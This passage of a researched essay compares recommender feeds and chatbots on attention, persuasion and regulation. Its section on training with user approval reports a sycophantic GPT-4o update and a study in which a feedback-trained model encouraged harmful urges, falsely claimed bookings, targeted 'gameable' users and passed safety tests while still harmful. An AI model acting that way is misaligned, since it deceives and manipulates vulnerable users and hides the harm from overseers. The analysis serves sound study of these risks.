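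Human creators also provide social connections that a better AI generator would not automatically replace. People follow particular creators for years, argue in the comments and talk about the same videos with their friends. Part of a feed's hold on them comes from other people using it, as it did for the students in Bursztyn and colleagues' study who wouldn't quit Instagram alone. A feed generated for one person lacks this pull because nobody else has seen its videos, so leaving it doesn't mean missing what friends are talking about.

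That argument is weaker for people who mainly use short-video apps to pass the time, many of whom may not care who made a clip if it is funny. It also applies less to AI videos that people make for one another. Vibes and Sora both let users share clips, and Meta promotes its standalone Vibes app as a place to create and share videos with friends. Sora's decline shows that sharing features alone don't keep an app popular, but OpenAI had to build an audience from scratch. Meta could put similar videos into feeds that billions of people already open every day.

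## Do chatbots hold as much attention as feeds, and do they influence people more?

People still spend several times as much time on feeds as on chatbots, but time spent is a poor guide to influence. In randomized trials, chatbots that researchers had instructed to persuade people changed opinions more than the altered feeds on Facebook, X or the imitation YouTube site did. However, few everyday chatbot conversations resemble those trials.

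### Counting the hours

Attention can be measured in person-hours a day:

person-hours = daily users × minutes per user ÷ 60

Meta's count of 3.64 billion daily users in September 2026 is a poor basis for estimating time spent on feeds because it includes people who only send messages. The count covers Facebook, Messenger, Instagram and WhatsApp together, according to KSAT's *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (2026). In July, Meta reported 2 billion daily users for Instagram and more than 2 billion for Facebook. Adding these figures double-counts people who use both apps, which is correct for estimating total time because their minutes on each app also add up.

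Meta tells investors how fast time spent is growing, but not how many minutes people spend. The control group in Allcott and colleagues' 2020 experiment spent about 43 minutes a day in the Facebook app. They were American volunteers during an election campaign, so the worldwide average is probably lower. This section assumes it is 20 to 40 minutes.

YouTube said in 2017 that people watched 1 billion hours of video a day, and in 2025 that they watched more than that on television sets alone. So 1 billion hours a day is a safe minimum, and 2 billion is a guess at the high end.

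Recommenders don't choose everything people see in these apps. Zuckerberg said in April 2024 that Meta's AI recommendation system delivered about 30 percent of posts in the Facebook feed and more than half of what people saw on Instagram, or roughly 40 percent across the two. These figures seem to cover only posts from accounts people don't follow. Meta's models also rank posts from friends, so a broader definition would include nearly all time spent in the feed and leave out only messages, searches and profile visits. For YouTube, the best available figure is an older one from the company, which attributed 70 percent of watch time to recommendations.

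For chatbots, the main input is OpenAI's figure of 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users in September 2026. Converting it to daily users requires knowing how often they come:

daily users = weekly users × average days of use per week ÷ 7

Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (2025) reported a panel estimate of 17 minutes a day per person in the ChatGPT app in November 2025. *State of AI 2026* (2026), from the market research firm Sensor Tower, gives a panel estimate of about 215 minutes per user per month. If the 17 minutes are per day of use, the average monthly user opens the app on 12.6 days a month (215 ÷ 17), or about three days a week. Weekly users are by definition more regular than monthly ones, so three days is a reasonable low value for them, while five is a guess.

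The number of messages fits either value. ChatGPT had over 700 million weekly users and 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. That is about eight messages per user on each day of use if people used it three days a week, or five if they used it five days a week.

| Quantity | Low | High | Basis |
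|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram daily users, added | 4 billion | 4 billion | Company counts |
| Minutes per daily user | 20 | 40 | Assumed |
| Share of that time chosen by a recommender | 40% | 80% | Company statement; high value assumed |
| YouTube hours a day | 1 billion | 2 billion | Company statement; high value assumed |
| Share of YouTube time chosen by a recommender | 70% | 70% | Company statement from 2018 |
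| Feed hours a day chosen by a recommender | 1.2 billion | 3.5 billion | Calculated |
| ChatGPT weekly users | 1.2 billion | 1.2 billion | Company count |
| Days of use per week | 3 | 5 | Assumed |
| ChatGPT daily users | 514 million | 857 million | Calculated |
| Minutes per daily user, app and website | 10 | 25 | Assumed |
| Addition for other chatbots | 40% | 40% | Estimated from panels |
| Chatbot hours a day | 0.12 billion | 0.5 billion | Calculated |

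The 40 percent addition comes from Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. The American Bazaar (2026) cites Sensor Tower's counts of over 1.1 billion monthly users for ChatGPT, 662 million for Gemini and 245 million for Claude. At 215, 100 and 120 minutes per user per month, respectively, that is about 130 million, 36 million and 16 million hours a day.

Based on these ranges, feeds could hold from 2.5 to 29 times as much attention as chatbots. The middle of each range gives a ratio of eight or nine. The table leaves out TikTok, Douyin, Kuaishou, X and Snapchat, which would raise the ratio, and DeepSeek, Grok, and the AI answers inside Google Search and WhatsApp, which would lower it.

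A separate estimate supports the chatbot range. Sensor Tower (2026) projected that people would spend 36 billion hours in generative AI apps in the first half of 2026, or 199 million hours a day. It also estimated that they spent about 23 billion hours on AI websites in the first quarter, or 256 million a day. The two figures total 455 million hours a day, near the top of the range. The website figure looks high because it implies 21 minutes per visit, more than ChatGPT's app users spend in a day. It may include tabs left open while people do something else.

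AI apps also account for a small share of the time people spend in mobile apps. According to *AI on Mobile Skyrockets* (2026), people spent 5.3 trillion hours in mobile apps in 2025, about 14.5 billion a day. The 199 million hours in AI apps would be 1.4 percent of that daily total.

The gap is closing quickly, since time in AI apps more than doubled in a year. If it kept doubling every year while time in feeds stayed flat, chatbots would catch up in about three years. But most of the growth has come from new users rather than longer use. Epoch AI reports that time per ChatGPT app user rose only about 6 percent between March and November 2025. Even if 4 billion people used a chatbot for 17 minutes a day, their daily total would be 1.1 billion hours, slightly less than the low estimate for feeds. To overtake feeds, chatbots would need both more users and more time per user.

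Some people already use chatbots for longer. Fortune (2026) cites an estimate of 34.7 minutes per daily user for Claude in January. OpenAI says teenagers use ChatGPT for an average of under 15 minutes a day, and fewer than 2 percent of them chat for over three hours straight (The Indian Express, *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*).

### What the hours leave out

A feed influences people by selecting among messages that other people wrote, and the posts it selects often contradict one another. A chatbot writes its own messages to one person and can answer that person's objections. A model's factual error or political slant can recur in millions of separate conversations, whereas a feed would need many creators who shared it to spread it as widely.

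People also consult chatbots before making decisions. In Epoch AI's poll, 30 percent of Americans who had used AI in the past week had asked it for advice, and 58 percent had used it to look something up. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) found that practical guidance, information and writing accounted for nearly 80 percent of conversations. In September 2026, according to OpenAI data reported in Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Data* (2026), 28.1 percent of messages were for practical guidance, 21.4 percent for writing and 20.2 percent for information.

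Someone who asks a chatbot whether to take a job and reads the answer in a minute may be more affected than someone who watches cooking videos on a feed for an hour. This is consistent with Kanwal and Tran's review, which found that preferences shift most easily when they are weak or uncertain, because people often ask for advice when they are uncertain.

But a chatbot, like a search engine, mostly responds to requests, and many requests leave little room for influence. About a third of ChatGPT messages concern work, and helping someone with a spreadsheet offers little chance to affect their politics.

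Minutes are an even less useful measure for AI agents, which act for people while those people do something else. Zuckerberg told investors in July that Meta would soon have personal agents that could work around the clock on people's health, relationships and finances. The company launched one, Muse, in August. By October, more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts, and about 25 percent of them used it on any given day, according to KSAT. An agent that compares ten hotels and books one makes a choice that a feed could only try to influence, and it takes almost none of the user's attention.

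### Trials in which chatbots tried to persuade

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent comparison of AI and human persuaders. Its four experiments included 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The persuader was either a person or one of six AI models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and participants did not know which. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a neutral topic.

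The researchers gave the humans plenty of help. Debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of preparation and could win up to £1,000. Some later returned for eight hours of coaching, where they could practice against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations.

| Human persuader | Shift in opinion compared with control, in points | AI's lead, in points |
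|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI models shifted opinion by about 13 points. Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human, depending on the group of humans.

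The AI seems to have been more persuasive because it wrote more. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to replies of human length and speed, it was no longer more persuasive than the coached debaters. The limit also cut checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12, and across all groups, the number of claims closely tracked how far people's views shifted.

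Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and participants were almost no more likely to suspect a persuader of making things up when more of its claims were wrong. This makes the result more worrying, but the result also suggests that a chatbot can use this advantage only on people willing to read 300 words at a time.

In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after chatting with an AI or with a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence over the control group, and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence. A £1 bonus that someone has just received is easy to give away, so this is weak evidence about larger sums.

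Most of the effect did not last. In September 2026 the researchers contacted participants again, five to ten months after their conversations about policy. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared. With only one follow-up, the study can't show whether opinions drifted back within days or over months.

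Earlier trials suggest that the size and durability of the effect depend on the subject. In a 2024 experiment by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, conversations with an AI reduced belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20 percent among people who had endorsed it, and the reduction had not faded two months later. Choices between candidates may be harder to change. In a trial during the 2024 US presidential race, an AI arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points toward her on a 100-point scale.

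### How far do the trials resemble daily use?

Hackenburg and colleagues' trials measure how well chatbots persuade when instructed to, and most chatbots have no such instruction most of the time. Participants also didn't choose the subject. They were paid about £12 an hour, and their conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. The researchers acknowledge that this much attention is hard to reproduce outside a paid survey. If a campaign messaged strangers, most would drop out before the second reply.

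The comparison with feeds is also uneven. Liu and colleagues gave both groups political videos and changed only how many took one side, so the groups differed by at most about half a video. Hackenburg and colleagues compared a one-sided argument with no argument. The equivalent chatbot experiment would give people two ordinary assistants with slightly different political leanings, and its effects would surely be much smaller than 13 points. They probably wouldn't be zero, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which conversations with general-purpose chatbots shifted people's political views.

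The number of people a message reaches may matter more than how persuasive it is, because reach varies far more, as Hackenburg and colleagues point out. Suppose a campaign's chatbot persuades 100,000 people and each keeps a shift of 1.9 points. A feed that moved 10 million people by 0.02 points would have about the same total effect, and no experiment described so far could detect a shift that small.

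The trials could also underestimate chatbots' influence in daily life. Participants talked to unfamiliar chatbots about topics they hadn't chosen. Many had several conversations, but each one within an experiment covered a different issue. A person who has consulted the same assistant for a year may trust it more, and the assistant may have a record of what they care about. Nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations build on each other. They can't simply add up, because a few 13-point shifts in a row would take most people to the end of the scale.

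### Training a chatbot on its users' approval

A chatbot company can produce a manipulative chatbot without intending to, by training on a signal that manipulation can raise. Clicks are such a signal for feed companies.

OpenAI came close to this in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive plans, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after the release. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. It thought other changes in the update, including those to memory, might also have contributed.

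The A/B test had looked good because users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response. The episode shows that asking people for their opinion doesn't fully solve the problems with clicks. A thumbs-up is closer to a stated preference than a minute of viewing is, but people often give it before they know whether the advice was good.

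Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied how far this kind of training could go. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training. It talked to simulated users, whose replies and ratings came from other language models. The researchers then trained it to make highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely, and repeated the cycle until the ratings stopped rising. The users' situations fell into four types:

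| Situation | What the simulated user wanted | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful urge, such as drug use | Encourage it |
| Booking | A ticket, although the booking tool was broken | Claim to have booked it, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice | Help deciding whether to try something harmful | Leave out the risks |
| Politics | An answer to a question that revealed their views | Agree, however extreme the views |

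These behaviors appeared within a few rounds of training and didn't require long-term planning, since each conversation lasted only one or two exchanges. When the researchers tried sequences of up to ten steps, training became unstable and the chatbot was not significantly more harmful.

In the therapy conversations, the researchers then made only a small share of users "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. Even at 2 percent, the chatbot learned to recognize these users from their descriptions and encouraged their harmful urges, while giving everyone else sensible advice.

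To see why, suppose a sensible reply earns +1 from an ordinary user and −1 from a gameable one, and a harmful reply earns the reverse. If 2 percent of users are gameable, giving everyone sensible replies averages 0.96 (0.98 − 0.02), and giving everyone harmful replies averages −0.96. A chatbot that can tell the two groups apart and gives harmful replies only to gameable users averages 1.00. The company would see satisfaction rise by about 4 percent, which looks like a modest success. If 2 percent of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users were gameable, that would be 24 million people.

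Safeguards only partly worked. Mixing in standard safety data, even as three-quarters of the training data, barely reduced the harm in the therapy conversations. It did improve the chatbot's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, which made the chatbot look safer than it was. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the chatbot from lying about tickets in the booking task, but it learned to discourage people from traveling instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

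Williams and colleagues chose situations in which they expected trouble, and the simulated users approved of harmful replies because the researchers had instructed them to. The experiment therefore doesn't show how common such users are or how badly a real product would behave, but it is good evidence of the mechanism. The same behaviors appeared with Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which was more than three times the size of Llama-3-8B.

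There is less evidence from real conversations. *Affective AI Safety* (Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco et al., 2026) cites an analysis of chats with people who had suffered negative outcomes, in which chatbots were sycophantic in more than 70 percent of messages. Because the analysis covers only people who came to harm, it can't show how sycophantic chatbots usually are or whether sycophancy caused the harm. The paper also cites research in which people who had talked to a sycophantic chatbot became surer they were in the right and less willing to resolve conflicts. If that holds outside the laboratory, some of the harm falls on people who never used the chatbot.

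### Subscriptions, advertising and pay by results

Companies design feeds for engagement largely because advertisers pay for it. Chatbot companies began by selling subscriptions instead. A subscriber pays the same for 10 messages a month as for 1,000, and each extra message costs the company money to answer. The company therefore wants subscribers to renew but has little reason to keep them talking.

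Advertising can make extra messages from free users profitable. If a reply costs half a cent in computing and the ads beside it bring in one cent, each extra message earns the company half a cent instead of losing half a cent. An estimated 17 percent of ChatGPT's daily users were seeing ads by May 2026 (Particle News, 2026). As replies get cheaper, it will become profitable to keep more free users talking.

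In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that it did not aim to hold people's attention and that it judged ChatGPT by whether people left having done what they came for, rather than by time spent. When it announced ads in January 2026, it repeated that it did not optimize for time spent and promised that ads would not influence ChatGPT's answers. But in the 2025 post it also said that it tracks whether people return each day, week or month, as a sign that the product is useful. Kuaishou trained its feed on return visits for commercial reasons, and this measure can't show whether people return to an assistant because it is useful or out of habit.

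OpenAI has gone further for teenagers. In *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), it promises features "to promote healthy use", and it has said it wants ChatGPT to be a tool for learning and not a substitute for real relationships. Teenagers who use ChatGPT for a long time get more frequent reminders to take a break. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI reported that in nearly half of the teenage conversations with a reminder, the user took a break or ended the chat within five minutes. Without a comparison group, this is weak evidence that the reminders work, because many long chats would have ended in the next five minutes anyway. If 40 percent would have ended anyway, the reminder changed fewer than 10 chats in 100.

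A company whose chatbot helps people shop has a reason to influence its answers. Sensor Tower reports that Amazon shoppers who use Rufus, the company's AI assistant, buy at nearly twice the rate of those who don't. Some of that difference must come from who uses Rufus, since shoppers who ask questions about a product are probably closer to buying it. But even a small effect of Rufus on purchases would be valuable to Amazon.

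Meta plans to charge businesses for some of its AI agents based on results. By July, more than a million businesses were using its agents each week to talk to customers or complete sales. Zuckerberg said then that Meta expected more of these products to work like its ads, where businesses pay only when Meta achieves results for them. A company paid per sale has a more direct reason to make its product persuasive than one paid for each minute people spend on a feed. Meta has not said that it trains these agents on sales results, but it has trained a model to write ad text that gets more clicks. Those ads are a few lines long, whereas an agent can keep talking until the customer decides.

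## How can this influence be measured and limited?

Only the companies that profit from holding people's attention can measure their own influence on a large scale. They already run holdouts, in which they withhold changes from some users to see how much engagement those changes add. If they also asked users with and without the changes the same questions every few months, they could learn whether a feed affects what people want.

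A large service can survey enough people to measure small effects. Detecting a 1-point shift in opinion, as in the earlier example, takes about 10,000 answers from each of two groups. If 2 percent of people respond, the company has to invite a million people, or 0.05 percent of Instagram's daily users. Surveys can mislead, though, if they miss people who leave. Suppose 600 of 1,000 users are satisfied, and a new feed drives away 100 of the dissatisfied ones. The satisfied share of users rises from 60 to 67 percent, although nobody has become happier.

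Researchers can reorder people's real feeds without the platform's help, as Piccardi and colleagues did on X with a browser extension. These extensions don't work inside phone apps, and they can rearrange only the posts the platform has already chosen to send. Studies that use them also depend on volunteers, usually a few thousand, which is too few to detect small effects.

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), its main law on online platforms, gives researchers another route. It lets them request internal data from platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to study risks to elections, mental health and other public interests. A national regulator vets each researcher and request. The detailed rules, which took effect in October 2025, include A/B test results as an example of data researchers can request. A team could therefore ask for the results of a long-run holdout on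 Instagram, but it could not make Meta run one. Companies can also object that a request would expose trade secrets. Enforcement has begun with access to public data, which is an easier matter. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to such data.

None of these arrangements measures how a recommender changes people's preferences over several years, or how several recommenders together affect the same person. Somebody in Instagram's control group may spend the evening on TikTok, and neither company has full data on that person's use of both apps. The arrangements also don't measure effects on people who don't use the apps.

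### Putting other goals into the value model

The simplest way to change what a feed optimizes is to add a term to its value model, as many platforms already do with predicted survey answers. In the earlier example, video A scored 0.45 and video B scored 0.74. Suppose a model trained on survey answers predicts a 60 percent chance that the user would say they wanted to see A, and a 20 percent chance for B. If this prediction has weight w, A scores 0.45 + 0.6w and B scores 0.74 + 0.2w, so A ranks higher when w exceeds 0.725.

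The result depends on how the company chooses w. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025) note in *CTRL-Rec* that platforms typically choose their weights through A/B tests. A company that judged those tests by the number of comments would keep w below 0.725, so the survey model would not change which video comes first. Because people were opening the app less often, Facebook similarly weakened its model of posts that were "bad for the world." A new term therefore helps only if the company also changes how it judges its tests.

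Quality signals work the same way, but some don't depend on the user. A platform might lower the score of any post that probably breaks its rules, or raise the score of news sources that independent raters trust. These signals are easier to collect than survey answers about every kind of post, but somebody has to decide what counts as quality.

### Rewarding agreement across groups

Bridging-based ranking rewards posts that win approval from people who usually disagree. Its best-known use is X's Community Notes, in which volunteers write corrections to posts and other volunteers rate them. X's published method is a form of matrix factorization:

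predicted rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's quality + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The method estimates all of these numbers from the ratings, so nobody has to label a rater as left-wing or right-wing. Suppose raters are equally generous, each has a viewpoint of +1 or −1, and overall approval averages 50 percent. Suppose also that four-fifths of the people who rate these two notes are at +1.

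| | Approval at +1 | Approval at −1 | Average approval | Note's viewpoint | Note's quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note P | 90% | 10% | 74% | 0.4 | 0 |
| Note Q | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.2 |

P has higher average approval because most of its raters share its viewpoint. The formula attributes P's popularity to that shared viewpoint, so Q scores higher on quality, the term X uses to decide which notes to show.

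Bridging, which favors posts that people on opposing sides both like, could correct a problem with ranking a feed by what users say they want. Milli and colleagues found that such a feed still contained many attacks on the other side. Those posts would rank low if the other side's opinion also counted. But an ordinary recommender mostly shows a post to people predicted to like it, so the company would have to show some posts to people who probably won't. Bridging also rewards agreement rather than truth, so an accurate but unpopular claim could rank below a pleasant one.

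Community Notes selects short corrections, so it is weak evidence of how bridging would affect a whole feed. The experiment by Piccardi and colleagues is more relevant because it reordered people's real feeds, but it tested removing hostility, not rewarding agreement.

### Letting users ask for what they want

CTRL-Rec, the method Carroll and colleagues propose, lets users change a feed with ordinary sentences, such as "I do not want to see political content after 8pm". It adds one term to the usual score:

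score = engagement score + w × (how well the item fits the request)

Scoring how well a billion items fit a user's request would take a language model 116 days if each item took a hundredth of a second. Carroll and colleagues instead used a language model to score movies against simulated requests, producing 220,000 training examples. They then trained a two-tower model, the design used for retrieval, to imitate those scores, with the user's request as an added input. The company can compute the items' side in advance, so each new request needs only one language model computation. This is fast enough for retrieval, so a request can bring in items that the engagement system would never have considered.

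CTRL-Rec lets people tell a recommender what they want in their own words. A request for "movies with a green ogre" returned two Shrek films, but also *Kung Fu Panda*, *Jumanji* and *Hook*. In a study with 19 users of Letterboxd, a film-rating site, CTRL-Rec increased people's satisfaction and sense of control without measurably reducing engagement. However, a study that small could only detect a very large loss of engagement, and its results may not apply to feeds, because choosing a film for the evening is not much like scrolling through a feed.

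Meta's "Your Algo" and "Shape Your Feed" also let people tell its recommenders what they want to see. There seems to be no public trial of how much these controls change feeds or how many people keep using them. Older controls have a poor record. Carroll and colleagues cite research showing that people rarely use buttons such as "See less often", and that the buttons often don't work. According to National Law Review's *Meta Settles Multistate Child Safety and Privacy Litigation* (2026), an internal document at the states' 2026 trial against Meta showed that 1.8 percent of teenagers used Instagram's "Take a Break" feature. But in the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, 89 percent of people set time limits when researchers guided them through it. How a company presents a control may matter as much as what the control can do.

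### A cap on how far preferences move

All of these methods change what a feed favors, but none of them limits how much the feed changes its users. Kanwal and Tran propose such a limit, which they call bounded influence. They compare a person's preferences under a recommender with what those preferences would have been under a baseline policy, meaning some other rule for choosing what to show. If D(t) is the distance between the two at time t, the recommender has to satisfy two conditions:

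D(t) ≤ δ at every step

D(0) + D(1) + … + D(T) ≤ B

Here δ is the cap on the distance at any one time, B is the budget for the sum of the distances, and T is the last step. Suppose a feed moves someone's interest in politics by 0.01 points a day on a 100-point scale, δ is 2 points and B is 50. After 100 days the distance is 1 point, half the cap, but the daily distances add up to 50.5, which exceeds the budget. A sudden shift of 1 point that fades after a day uses 1 point of the budget, while one that lasts uses all of it in 50 days. The budget therefore mostly restricts lasting changes.

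Kanwal and Tran intend δ to limit the speed of change, but their formula limits the distance from the baseline, so a recommender could use the whole allowance on the first day. To limit speed, the formula would have to cap the difference between D(t) and D(t − 1). Kanwal and Tran also compare average preferences, so a feed with an even chance of pushing a person 20 points to the left or 20 to the right would have an average shift of zero and pass both tests. Comparing the full range of possible outcomes would detect this influence.

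The hardest choice is which baseline to measure influence against. The penalty for induced preference shifts uses random recommendations, but those influence people too. A chronological feed depends on follows that an earlier algorithm may have shaped. Last year's recommender is a practical baseline because a company can keep some users on it, but the limit then covers only one year's change. Ten yearly versions that each move people 1 point could move them 10 points in total without any version exceeding a 1-point cap.

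What someone would have wanted without the system may be the wrong standard, even if it were known exactly. A recommender that helped a compulsive gambler lose interest in betting videos would use up its budget just as fast as one that increased his interest. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a no-intervention baseline is inadequate where people's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination, and suggest that a human tutor might be the right comparison in education. They do not specify the baseline, the limits or the measure of distance. A company also could not observe preferences directly and would have to infer them, for example by giving both groups the same set of items and comparing their choices. The proposal is a mathematical sketch, and Kanwal and Tran report no test of it.

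### What European law requires

The DSA requires every platform that uses a recommender to explain in its terms the main criteria that determine what people see, and why some count more than others. The largest platforms must also offer at least one version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling, the automated use of personal data to predict things such as a person's interests or behavior.

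A feed without profiling can still rank by engagement, for example by showing everyone the day's most popular posts. The option also leaves the default feed unchanged, and its value depends on how easily people can find and keep it. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to let Dutch users choose a feed without profiling and have that choice last, after the digital rights group Bits of Freedom complained that Facebook and Instagram kept returning people to the profiled feed.

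The DSA's rules on risk go further, requiring the largest platforms to assess whether their services endanger minors, mental health or elections, and to reduce the risks they find. The law lists changes to recommenders among the possible measures. The Commission has used these rules against designs it considers addictive. In 2024 TikTok agreed to withdraw from the EU a program that rewarded people for watching videos, and the Commission made that commitment binding. In February 2026 the Commission issued a preliminary finding that TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and highly personalized recommender broke the law. It suggested that TikTok might have to change the recommender. TikTok can contest the preliminary finding, so it does not show how much the Commission could finally require. The Commission opened a case against Meta in 2024 that also covers addictive design.

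The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors come closest to describing an objective other than engagement. They recommend that platforms rely more on what children say they want to see than on their behavior. They are not binding, but the Commission uses them to judge whether platforms meet their duty to protect minors.

### American laws and the Meta settlement

The United States has no comparable federal law, and states have concentrated on children. New York and California passed laws in 2024 that prohibit platforms from showing minors feeds personalized from their data unless a parent consents. Minors can still see posts from accounts they follow. Neither law regulates what a personalized feed optimizes for.

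Meta and other companies have challenged the California law. In 2025, a federal appeals court ruled that a challenge to how the law applies to a particular company requires that company's participation. That November, Meta filed its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025), which challenges what Meta calls the "personalized feeds restrictions".

The states have achieved more change through a lawsuit. In August 2026, during a trial over claims that it had designed its apps to be addictive to children and hidden the risks, Meta agreed to pay up to about $18 billion to settle with 52 attorneys general. It denies the allegations. The California Attorney General's Office, in *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), describes a multistate settlement with 51 attorneys general worth up to $17 billion over ten years. The $18 billion figure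 also includes a separate settlement with Texas, according to News Anyway's *Meta Teen Social Media Settlement Brings Platform Overhaul and $17bn Penalty* (2026). The judge approved the multistate deal the day the states announced it, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

For users under 18, the settlement requires Meta to:

- set a default limit of two hours a day, which only a parent can lift
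- block the apps by default from midnight to 6 a.m., again unless a parent lifts the block
- silence most notifications at night and during school hours
- hide counts of likes and reactions, and remove cosmetic surgery filters
- offer a feed that is not personalized

Meta also has to detect underage users more reliably, stop making misleading claims about its safety features, and give an independent auditor broad access to information. According to News Anyway, the auditor will assess whether the safety features work, and the settlement sets up a foundation to research teenagers' well-being.

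About $5.3 billion of Meta's settlement is due only if TikTok and YouTube adopt similar measures and make their own payments (Ashalem de Andres and Alacaci, 2026, *Meta agrees to pay up to $18B to settle social media addiction*). The time limit would then fall to one hour, and the night block would run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) describes the payment terms as an apparent attempt to limit Meta's competitive disadvantage if others don't join. A teenager who reaches the limit on Instagram can open TikTok, so a limit at one company may shift time between apps more than it reduces the total.

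The age threshold could help researchers measure the settlement's effects. People just under 18 and people just over it should be alike in most respects, but the limits apply only to the younger group. Comparing the two groups' sleep, mood and total screen time would give a fair estimate, provided that Meta knows users' real ages and shares the data. The estimate would miss effects that spread between friends on either side of the threshold.

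### Which rules reach the ranking objective

| Rule | What it affects | Effect on the ranking objective |
|---|---|---|
| DSA: explain main criteria | Notice | None |
| DSA: feed without profiling | Choice of feed | None in the default feed |
| DSA: reduce serious risks | Potentially any part of the service | Possible, case by case |
| EU guidelines on minors | Signals used for minors | Direct, but not binding |
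| California and New York laws | Who gets a personalized feed, by age and consent | None where a parent consents |
| Settlement: time limits and night block | Time | None |
| Settlement: feed that is not personalized | Choice of feed for minors | None in the default feed |
| Settlement: ban on misleading safety claims | Notice | None |

Under the settlement, a teenager who uses Instagram for 90 minutes a day can keep the same engagement-ranked feed. If the alternative feed proves as unpopular as "Take a Break", about 98 percent of teenagers will keep the engagement-ranked one. One critic quoted by Stocktonia, a California news site, urged Meta to make the alternative the default for teenagers.

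The Center for Digital Democracy (2026), an advocacy group, objects that the settlement does not change Meta's business model. It calculates that $1.7 billion a year is about ten days of Meta's profit. This comparison leaves out the cost of the design changes, which could exceed that amount if teenagers spend much less time on the apps. But the group is right that Meta still earns more when people stay longer.

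### What limits could cost

Reducing prediction can make a feed worse. In the 2020 experiments, people with chronological feeds spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram and saw more content from untrustworthy sources. Someone who follows few accounts would have little to see. A cap on influence could also stop a recommender from showing people things they would be glad to have found. These are good reasons to test a restriction before making it the default, although time spent can't show whether users have lost something they valued.

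Rules for minors are also easy to evade. The states said that children under 13 routinely gave Meta false birth dates. Better age checks would make this harder, but they require collecting more information from everyone, including adults, and privacy experts have warned about them. Companies can also comply in ways that achieve little, as the dispute over Meta's feed settings in the Netherlands shows.

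In the United States, the First Amendment limits what a government can require of a feed. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's decisions about which posts to include and promote as protected expression when the platform applies its own content standards. The majority did not decide whether the same protection covers feeds that respond only to how users behave online. A pure engagement ranker might therefore get less protection than one that expresses the company's views about good content. Real feeds combine the two approaches. X's code, for example, ranks posts by predicted responses and then applies the company's rules. A law requiring companies to promote "quality" or "bridging" posts would probably be harder to defend than one requiring an option to turn personalization off, because the first would replace the company's judgment with the government's.

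Even where courts would allow a law requiring feeds to reduce division, a government could use it against a protest movement by treating the movement as divisive. The EU's risk rules leave much of this kind of decision to the Commission, though companies now make such choices with less public scrutiny. A duty to run long holdout experiments and publish the results would give officials less control over content than a duty to promote particular values, and it would probably conflict less with speech law. Someone would still have to decide which outcomes to publish, and a list that included minutes of use but no measure of users' regret would favor existing feeds.
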